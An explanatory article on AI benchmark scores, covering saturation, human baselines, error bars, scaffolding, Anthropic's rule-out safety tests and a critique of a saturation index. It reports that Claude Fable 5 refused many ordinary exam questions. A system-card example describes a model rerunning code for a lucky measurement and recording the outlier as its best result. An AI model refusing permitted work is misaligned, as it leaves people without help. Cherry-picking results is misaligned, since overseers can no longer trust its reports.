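# Recurring patterns in AI benchmark results: saturation, gaps to human performance, and dependence on scaffolding

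## What a benchmark score is

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and researchers use it to compare AI systems. The result is usually one percentage per model. Developers publish these percentages in the reports that accompany new models, and companies and regulators use them as evidence of what a system can do. The term covers two different kinds of test. An exam-style benchmark consists of separate questions with checkable answers, and the model answers each in one go. An agentic benchmark sets tasks that take many steps, in which the model uses tools or acts in an environment that responds to it.

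Three patterns seem to recur in AI benchmark results. Scores on exam-style benchmarks climb until the test no longer separates the best models. On puzzle suites whose designers tried to make memorisation useless, people start far ahead of models, and the gap later narrows or closes. Scores on agentic benchmarks depend heavily on the software around the model. Each of these claims needs testing because it has a less interesting rival explanation. Top scores can stop rising because the answer key contains errors. Models can catch up with people because developers trained them on many similar puzzles, and two runs of the same model can score differently by chance. Choosing between such explanations requires some knowledge of how a score is produced.

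### From task to number

GPQA is an exam-style benchmark that Rein and colleagues published in 2024. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes it as a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by domain experts. Each question has four options, so random guessing earns 25%. GPQA Diamond is the hardest subset, with 198 questions.

Each question or task in a benchmark is called an item. To run an item from GPQA Diamond, the evaluator sends the model a prompt, which is text containing the question, its four options and an instruction on how to give the answer. The model then writes its reasoning and a letter. A grader, in this case a few lines of code, finds the letter and compares it with the answer key. A match counts as 1 and anything else as 0, including a correct answer in a form the code doesn't recognise. The benchmark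 score is the average over all 198 items, so a model with 190 matches scores 96%.

Producing a benchmark score involves many decisions. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance for evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, covers how the prompt is worded, how randomly the model chooses words, how much it reasons before answering, which company's servers run it, how many attempts it gets per item and how those attempts are combined. An evaluator who counts an item as solved when any one of several attempts succeeds will report a higher score than one who averages the same attempts. When answers can't be checked against a simple key, a second language model often grades them using a written rubric, and the guidance recommends checking its grades against those of human graders on a sample.

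Elicitation is the effort that goes into getting a model's best performance on a test. With too little of it, the score understates what the model can do. The score can also overstate what the model can do if an evaluator adjusts the prompt until the score on certain items goes up and then reports the score on those same items, because the prompt has been partly fitted to the test. The guidance therefore recommends that evaluators tune on one part of the items and report results on another.

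ARC-AGI-3 is an agentic benchmark made up of small video games. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the model sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press one of a few keys, undo a move or select a cell. It then sees the new grid and acts again. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the player had to work out in earlier ones. *Schema* (2026), a paper that uses the benchmark, explains that the score combines the levels a model completes with the number of actions it needed, relative to people who played the game for the first time, so it is not a share of correct answers. Later levels count more, and the penalty for taking more actions than the human figure is quadratic.

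A game of this kind needs far more supporting software than a multiple-choice question. This software, called the scaffold, builds the model's prompts, gives it tools, keeps its memory and determines when it stops. Many papers call it a "harness". In the game, it shows the model each new grid, passes its move to the game, controls how much of the earlier play it can still see, and ends the run. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) include interpreting the model's output, handling errors and shortening the history as it grows among the scaffold's tasks in an ordinary agentic test. In a multiple-choice exam, the scaffold does little more than send the question and collect the answer. Experiments are needed to measure how much changing the scaffold alone affects a score.

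### Who has seen the questions

Language models are trained on large collections of text, much of it from the web, which can include published benchmarks. Contamination is the presence of benchmark items, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. A model that was trained on a question may recall the answer without being able to work it out, and its score then overstates how well it would do on new questions.

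The usual defence is to keep the test set secret, to varying degrees. Anyone can download a public set, while only the owner and a few trusted parties can see a private one. A semi-private set falls between the two. *ARC Prize Verified*, the ARC Prize Foundation's testing policy, explains that the foundation needs one because testing a commercial model requires sending the tasks to servers it does not control. The foundation requires the companies to agree not to keep any of the data, but concedes that some may still leak over time. According to *Schema*, ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 private games. The foundation's leaderboard of frontier models uses the semi-private games, and its prize competition uses the private ones.

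Scores on the different sets are not interchangeable. In ARC-AGI-1, the oldest version of the series, the public tasks are easier than the semi-private ones, while in ARC-AGI-3 the public games are harder, so a score on public games can understate a model's ability as well as overstate it. The foundation also tracks the gap between public and semi-private scores, because a gap that narrows over the years can be a sign that the semi-private tasks have leaked. Other bodies keep the whole test private. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a programme in which developers volunteer their models for testing on data that the developers cannot access.

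Keeping a benchmark's tasks secret protects only those exact tasks. A developer can still train a model on thousands of tasks of the same type, and *ARC-AGI-3* argues that this can raise scores on a hidden set if the hidden tasks resemble the public ones too closely. A benchmark is called memorisation-resistant if its designers built it so that recalling training data should not help, usually by using tasks that are both new and hidden. The term describes the designers' intention, and whether a particular benchmark achieves it is an empirical question.

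### Ceilings and human baselines

A benchmark score should be compared with the benchmark's ceiling, the highest score a fully capable system could earn, which is often below 100%. As a hypothetical example, if the answer key for GPQA Diamond were wrong on six of the 198 questions, a model that answered every question correctly would score 97%. A higher score would be partly due to luck or to the model having learned the errors in the key.

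A benchmark is saturated when the top models score near its ceiling and can no longer be reliably told apart. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses the term stagnation for cases where the top models bunch together well below the ceiling. A stagnant benchmark may start to separate models again once a better training method arrives, so the two states call for different responses. They are hard to distinguish in practice because the true ceiling is seldom known. The paper uses the highest score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling and bases a formal index of saturation on it.

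Researchers also commonly compare models against a human baseline, which is a human result together with the rule that produced it. The rule can matter as much as the people. On the full GPQA set, experts who held or were pursuing a doctorate in the relevant field scored 65%, or 74% after excluding questions on which they recognised mistakes in retrospect. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, with unrestricted web access and an average of more than half an hour per question.

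None of these figures applies to GPQA Diamond. Its makers kept a question only if both experts who checked it answered correctly and most of the non-experts did not. Those experts have a perfect score on the subset because of how it was selected, so their score does not show how a new expert would do. ARC-AGI-3 uses a count of actions as its human baseline, so "human level" there refers to using few moves as well as solving the game. Akhtar and colleagues leave human performance out of their definition of saturation, partly because good baselines are often missing and partly because a test can still separate models after all of them have passed the human baseline.

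### What the score describes

Suppose a model scores 55% on a benchmark of programming tasks. A company that wants to buy the model with its scaffold can read the score as describing the two together, which is what the evaluator ran. A researcher who compares it with another model's 50% is treating it as a measure of the model alone. Someone who compares it with the previous year's best score of 20% is using it to judge how hard the test still is and how much room remains for higher scores.

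Zhang and colleagues argue that a score is well defined only as a measure of the model plus its scaffold, and that the other readings need information that a single published number lacks. This is hard to dispute for agentic benchmarks. If the two models ran in different scaffolds, the five-point difference reflects both the models and the scaffolds, and nobody can separate their effects afterwards. The objection is much weaker for exam-style tests and single-answer puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 without tools or agent software, so a model receives a puzzle and returns a grid. Such a score comes close to describing the model, though only at the stated level of reasoning effort.

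Giving every model the same scaffold can lower some models' scores, because a prompt or scaffold that suits one model may suit another badly. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that evaluators should always grade outputs by the same standard. How far they standardise the conditions under which models produce those outputs should, it says, depend on whether they want a controlled comparison or an estimate of each model's best performance. The same models can rank differently under these two aims without either ranking being wrong.

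### How much of a score is chance

A benchmark contains some questions and not others. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposes to treat the items as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar questions that the authors might have written. Another draw would have given a somewhat different score, and the standard error measures the typical size of that difference. For items marked right or wrong it is

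SE = √( s(1 − s) / n )

where s is the score as a fraction and n the number of items. The term s(1 − s) is the variance of a single right-or-wrong result, dividing by n gives the variance of the average, and the square root turns this back into the units of the score. A range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score forms the usual 95% confidence interval.

For a model that scores 96% on GPQA Diamond, s(1 − s) is 0.96 × 0.04, or 0.0384. Dividing by 198 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.0139, about 1.4 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from roughly 93% to 99%, but it is approximate because the model got only eight questions wrong. Lower scores have larger standard errors. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks, measured Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 84.8% on the same test, with a standard error of 2.6 points. Google had reported 86.4%, and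 a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

The difference between two models' scores combines the uncertainty in both. Its standard error is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. If one model scores 96% and another 94%, the standard error of the difference is 2.2 points, which is more than the difference itself. The 95% interval runs from about 2 points in favour of the lower scorer to 6 points in favour of the higher.

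When both models have answered the same questions, Miller recommends comparing them item by item. This is more precise because the same questions tend to be hard for different models, and the comparison cancels out that shared difficulty. Even this method doesn't show that the leader here is better. A gap of two points on 198 items is a net difference of four questions. In the case most favourable to the leader, it got everything right that its rival did, plus four more questions. If the models were equally good, each of those four would be equally likely to favour either model, and all four would favour the same model one time in eight. Researchers normally require a probability of one in twenty or less before they call a difference real.

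Adding items reduces the sampling error, but slowly. By the simple formula, a gap between 94% and 96% takes about 900 items to reach significance at the 95% level, and a gap between 78% and 80% takes about 3,200. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such calculations, also warns that a two-point gap is often within the noise on a benchmark of a few thousand items. When a benchmark contains the same question in several languages, or many questions about one passage, the items are not independent, and Miller found that the correct standard error could be three times what the simple formula gives.

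Repeated runs average out a model's inconsistency on a given question, but not the luck of which questions the authors chose. How much that luck matters depends on the claim. NIST's *New Report*, from February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on exactly these items, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on the wider population of questions like them. The simple standard error is too large for benchmark accuracy. With enough runs, two models may differ clearly on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond while the evidence about the wider population stays inconclusive. A claim that one model is better at graduate-level science concerns the wider population, so the 1.4 points apply.

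## How quickly scores on exam-style benchmarks reached the top

When GPQA came out in late 2023, the best reported result with GPT-4 was about 39%. In February 2026, Anthropic listed GPQA Diamond scores of 91.3% for its own Claude Opus 4.6, 91.9% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 93.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The standard error at this level is about two points, so the test could no longer show which of the three was best. A few months later, the blogger thezvi reported in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic's new flagship had scored 94% and that the company considered the test saturated.

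GPQA Diamond had replaced easier exams. MMLU consists of four-option questions in 57 school and professional subjects, GSM8K of primary-school word problems, and MATH of problems from school competitions. OpenAI's models passed 90% on all three between March 2023 and September 2024. Complaints about saturation began earlier. Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023), an interview about that year's AI Index report, cites ImageNet, an image-recognition test. The best score on it reached 91% in 2021 and rose only 0.1 points the next year.

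Humanity's Last Exam was meant to be much harder for models. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. According to the University of Sydney (2026), the organisers tested every question on leading models and rejected any that a model answered correctly. When the exam was released in early 2025, OpenAI's o1 had the highest score, at 8.0%, and GPT-4o scored 2.7%. These scores were low partly because the selection process had removed questions that models could already answer.

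### The same exam under different conditions

Within weeks of the exam's release, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's deep research had scored 26.6%, compared with roughly 9% for the previous leaders. Deep research is an agent that searches the web for up to half an hour before it answers. It also ran on a newer model, o3, so the jump reflects both the tools and the model. The exam had over 3,000 questions at the time, and later versions have 2,500.

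Later records are just as hard to compare. LLM Stats' leaderboard *Humanity's Last Exam* ranked Claude Mythos Preview first in May 2026, with 64.7%. In August, AnotherWrapper's *Humanity's Last Exam (No Tools)* gave the top score as 59%, for the newer Claude Mythos 5. The lower score probably reflects the ban on tools, since nothing else suggests that the newer model was weaker. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* also criticizes other leaderboards for mixing scores on the full exam with those on its text-only questions.

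Safety filters have also made some scores harder to interpret. Claude Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 with stricter safeguards. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam and scored 53%. If the evaluator counted refusals as wrong answers, Fable 5 got 58% of the remaining questions right, very close to Mythos 5's score of 59%.

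The effect on GPQA Diamond was much larger. When Fable 5 refused a question, the testing company Vals AI passed it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the two models together scored 93.18%. The score was 55.56% when refusals were counted as failures. The difference is about 75 of the 198 questions, so Opus 4.8 supplied more than a third of the correct answers in the score listed under Fable 5's name.

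The table below gives the test conditions next to each score. "Self-reported" means the model's developer ran the test. FrontierMath Tier 4, in the last rows, is Epoch AI's set of about 50 research-level mathematics problems.

| Benchmark | Date | Score | Model | Source and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Sept 2020 | 44% | GPT-3 | Benchmark's makers |
| MMLU | March 2023 | 86% | GPT-4 | Self-reported |
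| MMLU | Sept 2024 | 92% | o1 | Self-reported |
| MATH | March 2021 | 7% | GPT-2 | Benchmark's makers |
| MATH | Sept 2024 | 95% | o1 | Self-reported; subset of 500 questions |
| GSM8K | Oct 2021 | 55% | GPT-3 with extra training and an answer checker | Self-reported; OpenAI also made the benchmark |
| GSM8K | March 2023 | 92% | GPT-4 | Self-reported; OpenAI had trained the model on some of the benchmark's practice questions |
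| GPQA Diamond | Nov 2023 | 39% | GPT-4 | Benchmark's makers |
| GPQA Diamond | Feb 2026 | 93.2% | GPT-5.2 | As listed by Anthropic |
| GPQA Diamond | June 2026 | 94% | Claude Fable 5 / Mythos 5 | Self-reported, via thezvi |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Early 2025 | 8.0% | o1 | University of Sydney; questions filtered against models |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Feb 2025 | 26.6% | Deep research | Fortune; web search |
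| Humanity's Last Exam | May 2026 | 64.7% | Claude Mythos Preview | LLM Stats; tool use unspecified |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Aug 2026 | 59% | Claude Mythos 5 | AnotherWrapper; no tools |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sept 2026 | 61.4% | Leading model | Text-only questions |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | about 5% | Leading model | Original problems |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | May 2026 | 48% | Leading system | Original problems |
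| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Sept 2026 | 97.6% | GPT-6 Astra | Corrected set of problems |

### Why scores rise slowly, then fast, then slowly

Scores on a benchmark can stay near zero for a long time, rise sharply within a year and then climb slowly towards the maximum. A model whose ability grows at a steady rate will produce the same curve if most items are of medium difficulty, so the sharp rise does not necessarily mean that progress sped up.

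Suppose that ability and difficulty lie on a common scale, and that a model solves every item whose difficulty is below its ability θ. Suppose also that the difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The score is then the share of items below θ:

score = Φ( (θ − μ) / σ )

where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given point. As θ rises, the model gains the items whose difficulty it is just passing. There are few of these at first, because few items are very easy. There are many around the mean and few again at the hard end.

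The score reaches 10% when θ is 1.28σ below the mean and 90% when it is 1.28σ above. Ability must cover the 2.56σ in between, and if it grows by v units a year this takes

T = 2.56 σ / v

If σ = 6 and v = 15, for example, the distance is 15.4 units and the climb takes 1.03 years. The score rises by about two points a month when it is at 5% or 95%, and by more than eight when it is at 50%. Someone who extrapolated the early gains in a straight line would expect the test to last several years.

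The time the climb takes, T, is proportional to σ, the spread in item difficulty. A test whose items are similarly hard saturates quickly because a model that can solve one item is close to being able to solve nearly all of them. The climb takes four months when σ = 2 and two years when σ = 12.

In practice, a model's chance of solving an item rises gradually as its ability passes the item's difficulty. If this rise also follows a normal curve, with spread τ, the formula still holds with √(σ² + τ²) in place of σ. Even if all items were equally difficult, the score would then take a time of 2.56τ/v to rise from 10% to 90%.

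Exam designers therefore face a trade-off. Doubling σ doubles the life of the test, but it also halves the gap in scores between two models of given abilities near the middle of the range. Because sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, detecting the smaller gap takes four times as many items. Rejecting every question that current models can answer, as Humanity's Last Exam did, also delays saturation, because it makes the whole test harder relative to the models. However, it removes the easy end of the difficulty distribution, and the narrower spread makes scores climb faster once models begin to answer questions correctly.

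On real exams, the curve starts above zero because of guessing (at 25% with four options) and flattens out below 100% because some questions are faulty. Its shape also depends on assuming that question difficulties are normally distributed. If they were spread evenly, the score would rise in a straight line.

### Do benchmarks last less long than they used to?

The benchmarks started at very different scores, with GSM8K at 55% on release and MATH at 7%, so comparing the months each took to reach 90% would be unfair. The formula roughly corrects for this by converting each score to a position on the normal curve. The distance in σ between a benchmark's first and last scores in the table, divided by the time between them, gives the models' average pace, and that pace determines how long the climb from 10% to 90% would take.

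With scores on the two four-option tests adjusted for guessing, the climb took 5.4 years on MMLU, 2.9 on MATH, 2.8 on GSM8K, 2.9 on GPQA Diamond, 2.5 on Humanity's Last Exam (without tools) and ten months on FrontierMath Tier 4. The climb was longest on the oldest of the six benchmarks and shortest on the two newest, which seems at first to support the claim that benchmarks are lasting for less and less time.

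The evidence for the trend is weaker than it looks. The four benchmarks in the middle came out between 2021 and early 2025, and the lengths of their climbs differ by less than half a year, well within the error of this crude method, so the trend depends on the two benchmarks at the ends. One of these, MMLU, covers everything from school subjects to professional law. Its questions therefore probably vary unusually widely in difficulty, and the formula predicts a long climb for such a benchmark at any rate of progress.

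The FrontierMath problem set was corrected before the last score, after Epoch AI found errors in it, and the correction alone could have raised scores. At the pace scores rose on the original problems between July 2025 and May 2026, the climb would take about 16 months. This is still the fastest of the six benchmarks, though the starting score of 5% represents only two or three problems.

Even if the time to reach top scores had clearly shortened, the cause would still be unclear. A benchmark's score history can be used to estimate only the ratio of σ, the spread of difficulty, to v, the rate of progress. A narrower spread and faster progress therefore have the same effect on the scores, and telling them apart requires a scale shared by many benchmarks.

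Scores on Humanity's Last Exam have risen somewhat more slowly than its makers thought they might. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports that they considered a score above 50% plausible by the end of 2025. On 12 February 2026 the record was 48.4%, set by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. At the pace up to then, the best model would have scored just over 70% by August, but the best score without tools was 59%.

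Progress on these questions may have slowed, or the February score may have come from more generous conditions. The highest achievable score may also be well below 100%, since reviewers have found errors in this exam too. Human experts score around 90% in their own fields, according to Live Science, though some of that shortfall must come from their own mistakes.

A more basic objection is that people cite the benchmarks where scores rose to the top quickly and forget the others. A table of six famous tests does not correct for this. Larger collections are also selective. According to Stanford HAI, the AI Index team looked at about 50 benchmarks for its 2023 report and left some out because scores had barely moved.

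Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks in 61 documents from major developers, and kept those that appeared in at least five separate reports. A test that saturated within a few months could hardly have met that condition, and neither could one that developers quietly dropped because their models did badly on it. Leaving out the first kind makes saturation look slower than it is, while leaving out the second makes it look faster, and nobody knows which effect is larger. A fair study would follow every benchmark released in a given year, including the obscure ones.

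Changes in how models take the exams also favour recent models. GPT-3 answered MMLU questions directly, whereas o1 writes out a long chain of reasoning first, and some later systems can search the web. These changes improve what users can get from a system, but they also mean that part of the later, steeper climbs in scores came from new ways of running models, not only from better models. There is fairly good evidence that difficult exams released since 2021 have lasted two to three years before scores reached the top. The claim that they now last much less time depends on FrontierMath.

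### Safety tests that can no longer rule anything out

Saturation causes the most serious practical problems when a developer relies on a low score to rule out a dangerous capability. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, sets capability thresholds that call for stronger safeguards. In early 2026 one of these thresholds, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Nobody can test this directly, so Anthropic used rule-out tests, which set easier tasks that any model with the capability should manage. A model that fails them almost certainly lacks the capability, but one that passes may or may not have it.

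A rule-out test therefore no longer serves its purpose once a model passes its threshold, even if the score is far below the maximum. Anthropic also calls such tests saturated, which stretches the meaning of the word. On one of its internal suites of research tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.612 against a threshold of 0.6. Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview scored 0.65. The suite may still have separated the two models, but it could no longer help determine whether either was safe.

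Opus 4.6 exceeded another threshold by a wider margin, making the training code for a small language model run 34 times faster when the threshold was four. In a task on optimising low-level code, it achieved a speed-up of 190 times with the standard scaffold and 427 times with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that a speed-up of 300 times would take a human expert about 40 hours, so the model passed that mark only with the experimental scaffold.

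The model still missed some thresholds. Its compiler for an unfamiliar programming language passed 66% of the complex tests, below the threshold of 90%. It solved an average of 21.2 of 45 hard programming tasks from the public benchmark SWE-bench Verified, below the threshold of 22.5. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that most of its automated tests in this area no longer provided useful evidence, and said it would probably discontinue them.

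In their place, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff, which asked whether three months of work on scaffolding and tools could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two said the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the worrying answers, some of whom had contradicted themselves elsewhere in the survey. All five either had had a different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The company reported the result as 0 of 16.

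The follow-up may well have corrected misunderstandings. But Anthropic describes no similar conversation with the other eleven, and questioning only one side can move the result in only one direction. The evaluation organisation METR also observed in its outside review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, that Anthropic's finding rested primarily on this survey.

By April, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview stated that the suite of research tasks no longer provided evidence that the model falls short of the threshold. According to the text, the model exceeds each task's threshold, but the accompanying table shows one exception, the compiler task, where the model scored 77% against a threshold of 90%.

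Anthropic had meanwhile changed the threshold to whether a model could replace the company's entire research staff at competitive cost, or roughly double the pace of AI progress. In a new survey of 18 employees, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three more months of work on its scaffold. The company held no follow-up conversations this time, though it suspected they would have lowered the numbers.

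Anthropic gave more weight to its daily experience of using the model, which led the responsible officer to judge that the model was not close to replacing researchers. The card includes examples of failures that support this judgement. In one, the model repeatedly reran the same code in search of a lucky measurement and recorded an outlier as its new best result.

Anthropic also examined the trend in an index that combines many benchmarks. Progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9 to 4.3, depending on where the analysts split the data. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed the speedup to human research. The index has the same weakness as the tests it was meant to supplement, because few of its benchmarks were hard enough to measure the new model precisely. Anthropic said it was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

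In its tests of biological risk, Anthropic dropped the question sets that an earlier model had saturated and kept others, including a set of virology questions with images. Mythos Preview scored 57% on the virology questions, while human experts averaged 22%. The company relied more on trials with people.

In one trial, biologists with doctorates had 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol, with or without a model's help, and graders checked it for 18 possible critical failures. Protocols written with Mythos Preview contained 4.3 on average, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6. Anthropic would have considered anything below 1.8 notable, so scores on this measure can still improve. The measure is also imprecise, since the groups had about a dozen members or fewer and participants with the older Opus 4.5 did better than those with Opus 4.6, perhaps because they had four days for the task instead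 of three.

In cybersecurity, Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of the public benchmark Cybench when given 30 attempts per task. Anthropic wrote that it could no longer use its existing benchmarks to track progress in the field. Harder tests followed. By November 2026, one of them, ExploitBench, was also essentially saturated, according to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card. Another, ExploitGym, was far from saturated, with 341 of 869 tasks solved, though some of the rest may be impossible.

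The system card for Mythos 5.2 concluded that the model had not reached the threshold for AI research. A day after the release, according to thezvi, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for investors that it had decided the threshold was met. Its policy applies when the company observes or expects a sufficient acceleration, and Anthropic based the decision on what it expected of future models, not on a test. thezvi argues that the current model should already have counted. He points to an estimate that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.88, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, so a doubling cannot be ruled out.

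## A statistical study of saturation across 60 benchmarks

Finding out how common saturation is, and which kinds of benchmark avoid it, takes a larger sample than a few famous exams and a definition that works for every benchmark in it. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt. It tracked the best score over time on 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing from Papers With Code, a public repository of results. About half had results from fewer than three dates, too few to show a trend.

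The survey had enough data on 654 of the benchmarks to sort their score curves by shape. Of 1,079 curves (some benchmarks have several metrics), 460 kept rising, 378 rose early and then flattened, and 241 stayed flat for a long time before a sudden jump. A flat curve can mean that scores have reached the ceiling, that methods have stopped improving, or that researchers have lost interest in the benchmark. The curve looks the same in each case, so the survey shows that plateaus are common but not how many are due to saturation.

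Akhtar and colleagues presented a more formal study at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. They calculated a saturation index for each of 60 benchmarks from the scores of its top five models, then looked for benchmark properties associated with a high index.

### Choosing the benchmarks

Most of the sample came from the developers' own reports, published between January 2022 and November 2025 by companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. A search of highly cited papers produced two more candidates. Akhtar and colleagues dropped benchmarks that use images or sound, that have unclear scoring rules or that lack a reasonably current leaderboard. They then added some multilingual, templated and open-ended benchmarks, because otherwise there would have been too few of these to compare with the rest. (A templated benchmark generates its questions from fixed patterns with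 changing details.)

A team of 23 researchers recorded the properties of each benchmark, such as its age, its number of items, who wrote it and whether the answers are public. A second person reviewed each entry. The final list runs from MMLU and GSM8K to Humanity's Last Exam, and includes a few agentic benchmarks. Because the team added benchmarks to fill gaps, the proportion of saturated benchmarks applies only to these 60, not to benchmarks in general.

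### The saturation index

Let s₁ be the score of the best model, s₅ the score of the fifth best and n the number of items. The index S comes from three steps:

SE = √( [ s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅) ] / √n )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

The first line is the usual standard error of a difference between two scores, with √n in place of n. A benchmark with 10,000 items is therefore treated as if it had 100. R is the gap between the first and fifth models' scores divided by this enlarged standard error. S is 1 when there is no gap and falls towards 0 as the gap widens. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation very high from 0.9, high from 0.7, moderate from 0.3, low from 0.01 and very low below that.

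Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 items and the first and fifth models score 92% and 89%. The two variances are 0.0736 and 0.0979, which add up to 0.1715. Dividing by 100 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.041, or 4.1 percentage points. The three-point gap is then 0.72 standard errors, and S is 0.59, which is moderate saturation.

If the formula uses all 10,000 items, the standard error is only 0.41 points, R rises to 7.2, and S is practically zero. By ordinary statistical standards, the first model is clearly better than the fifth on questions of this kind, yet the index rates the benchmark as well on the way to saturation.

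Akhtar and colleagues use √n to keep the index from depending too strongly on the size of the test. This choice has some merit, because leaderboards mix results from different prompts and settings, answer keys contain errors, and neither problem shrinks as a test gets longer. But the square root isn't based on any measurement of these problems. The researchers could instead have added an estimate of the resulting error to the ordinary standard error.

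This choice greatly affects the index. The paper gives the index for five benchmarks as examples, and the last two columns below show the same calculation with the full number of items.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap, first to fifth | R, published | S, published | R, full n | S, full n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 1.40 | 0.14 |
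| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 2.88 | below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 4.15 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 1.23 | 0.22 | 8.70 | below 0.001 |

All five move to a lower category. The first and fifth models remain indistinguishable by either method on LiveBench, a regularly updated mixed set of questions, and on MATH-500, a subset of the MATH competition problems, because R stays below the usual cut-off of 1.96. LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, is highly saturated according to the published index, although an ordinary test would distinguish the two models.

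The published figures for Humanity's Last Exam also conflict with the paper's description. Akhtar and colleagues write that the gap there exceeds the uncertainty and that the exam still separates models well, but they propose treating models as alike when R is below 1.96, and R for this exam is 1.23. For TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, they also write that the gap exceeds the uncertainty, but by their own formula it is smaller than one standard error. Their conclusions about both benchmarks are reasonable, but only the ordinary standard error supports them.

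Using the full number of items would not fix the index, because the categories would then be too strict. If five models are equally good and their errors are independent, chance will still put the best about 1.6 standard errors above the worst on average. An R of 1.6 gives an S of 0.08, which counts as low saturation. The categories are therefore best read as a ranking of benchmarks by how tightly their top scores cluster, with boundaries set by convention.

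### Nearly half the benchmarks

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, and 14 of these reached 0.9. The count of 29 is the study's best-known result and the basis for its statement that nearly half the benchmarks are saturated.

An index of 0.7 corresponds to a gap of about 0.6 of the enlarged standard errors. On a benchmark with 1,000 items and top scores around 90%, any gap up to 4.5 points is within that limit. A gap of 4.5 points is more than three times the ordinary standard error, so an ordinary statistical test would easily detect it. Using the full number of items could only lower the count of 29, though the five published examples do not show by how much.

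The two methods often agree for small tests. The paper's top five GPQA Diamond scores range from 87.7% for Grok 4 to 82.9% for GLM 4.6. That gap is 1.35 ordinary standard errors on 198 questions, so the test could not reliably separate the first model from the fifth. The paper's example entry for the benchmark mistakenly gives 564 questions, but correcting this only raises the index from 0.80 to 0.88.

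The index also depends only on the first and fifth scores. If four models score 92% on a test of 1,000 items and the fifth scores 80%, S is 0.14, or low saturation, even though the test cannot show which of the top four is best. Such errors would make the count of saturated benchmarks too low.

Researchers define saturation differently. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) treats a benchmark as saturated when more than half of the models tested score above 80%. SNIPS, a test of recognising what a user wants from a smart-home assistant, meets this definition because 32 of 41 models scored above 80%. This definition takes into account all the models tested, including weak ones, whereas Akhtar and colleagues consider only the top models, so a benchmark can easily be saturated by one definition and not by the other.

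### Close together, but where?

The index measures only one of the two conditions for saturation, whether the top models have similar scores. It does not measure whether those scores are close to the ceiling, because it uses the best observed score as the ceiling. The leading model is therefore always at the ceiling, whether it scores 99% or 40%.

The formula is also slightly biased in the wrong direction. The term s(1 − s) is largest at 50% and shrinks towards 100%, so the same gap yields a higher index when scores are lower. LiveBench has twice as many items as MATH-500 and a slightly wider gap, both of which should lower its index. Its index is still higher, at 0.99 against 0.92, because its top scores are around 79% while those on MATH-500 are between 98% and 99%. Akhtar and colleagues describe LiveBench as a case of stagnation, but it meets the same threshold as the benchmarks they count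 as saturated.

A reanalysis in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) suggests that other benchmarks follow the same pattern as LiveBench. Majumdar plotted the index against the best score for the study's benchmarks in code, mathematics and question answering, and added published results for seven writing benchmarks. The mathematics benchmarks with a high index all had nearly perfect top scores. Most of the writing benchmarks and two older question-answering sets, Natural Questions and QuAC, also had a high index, but their top scores were well short of perfect.

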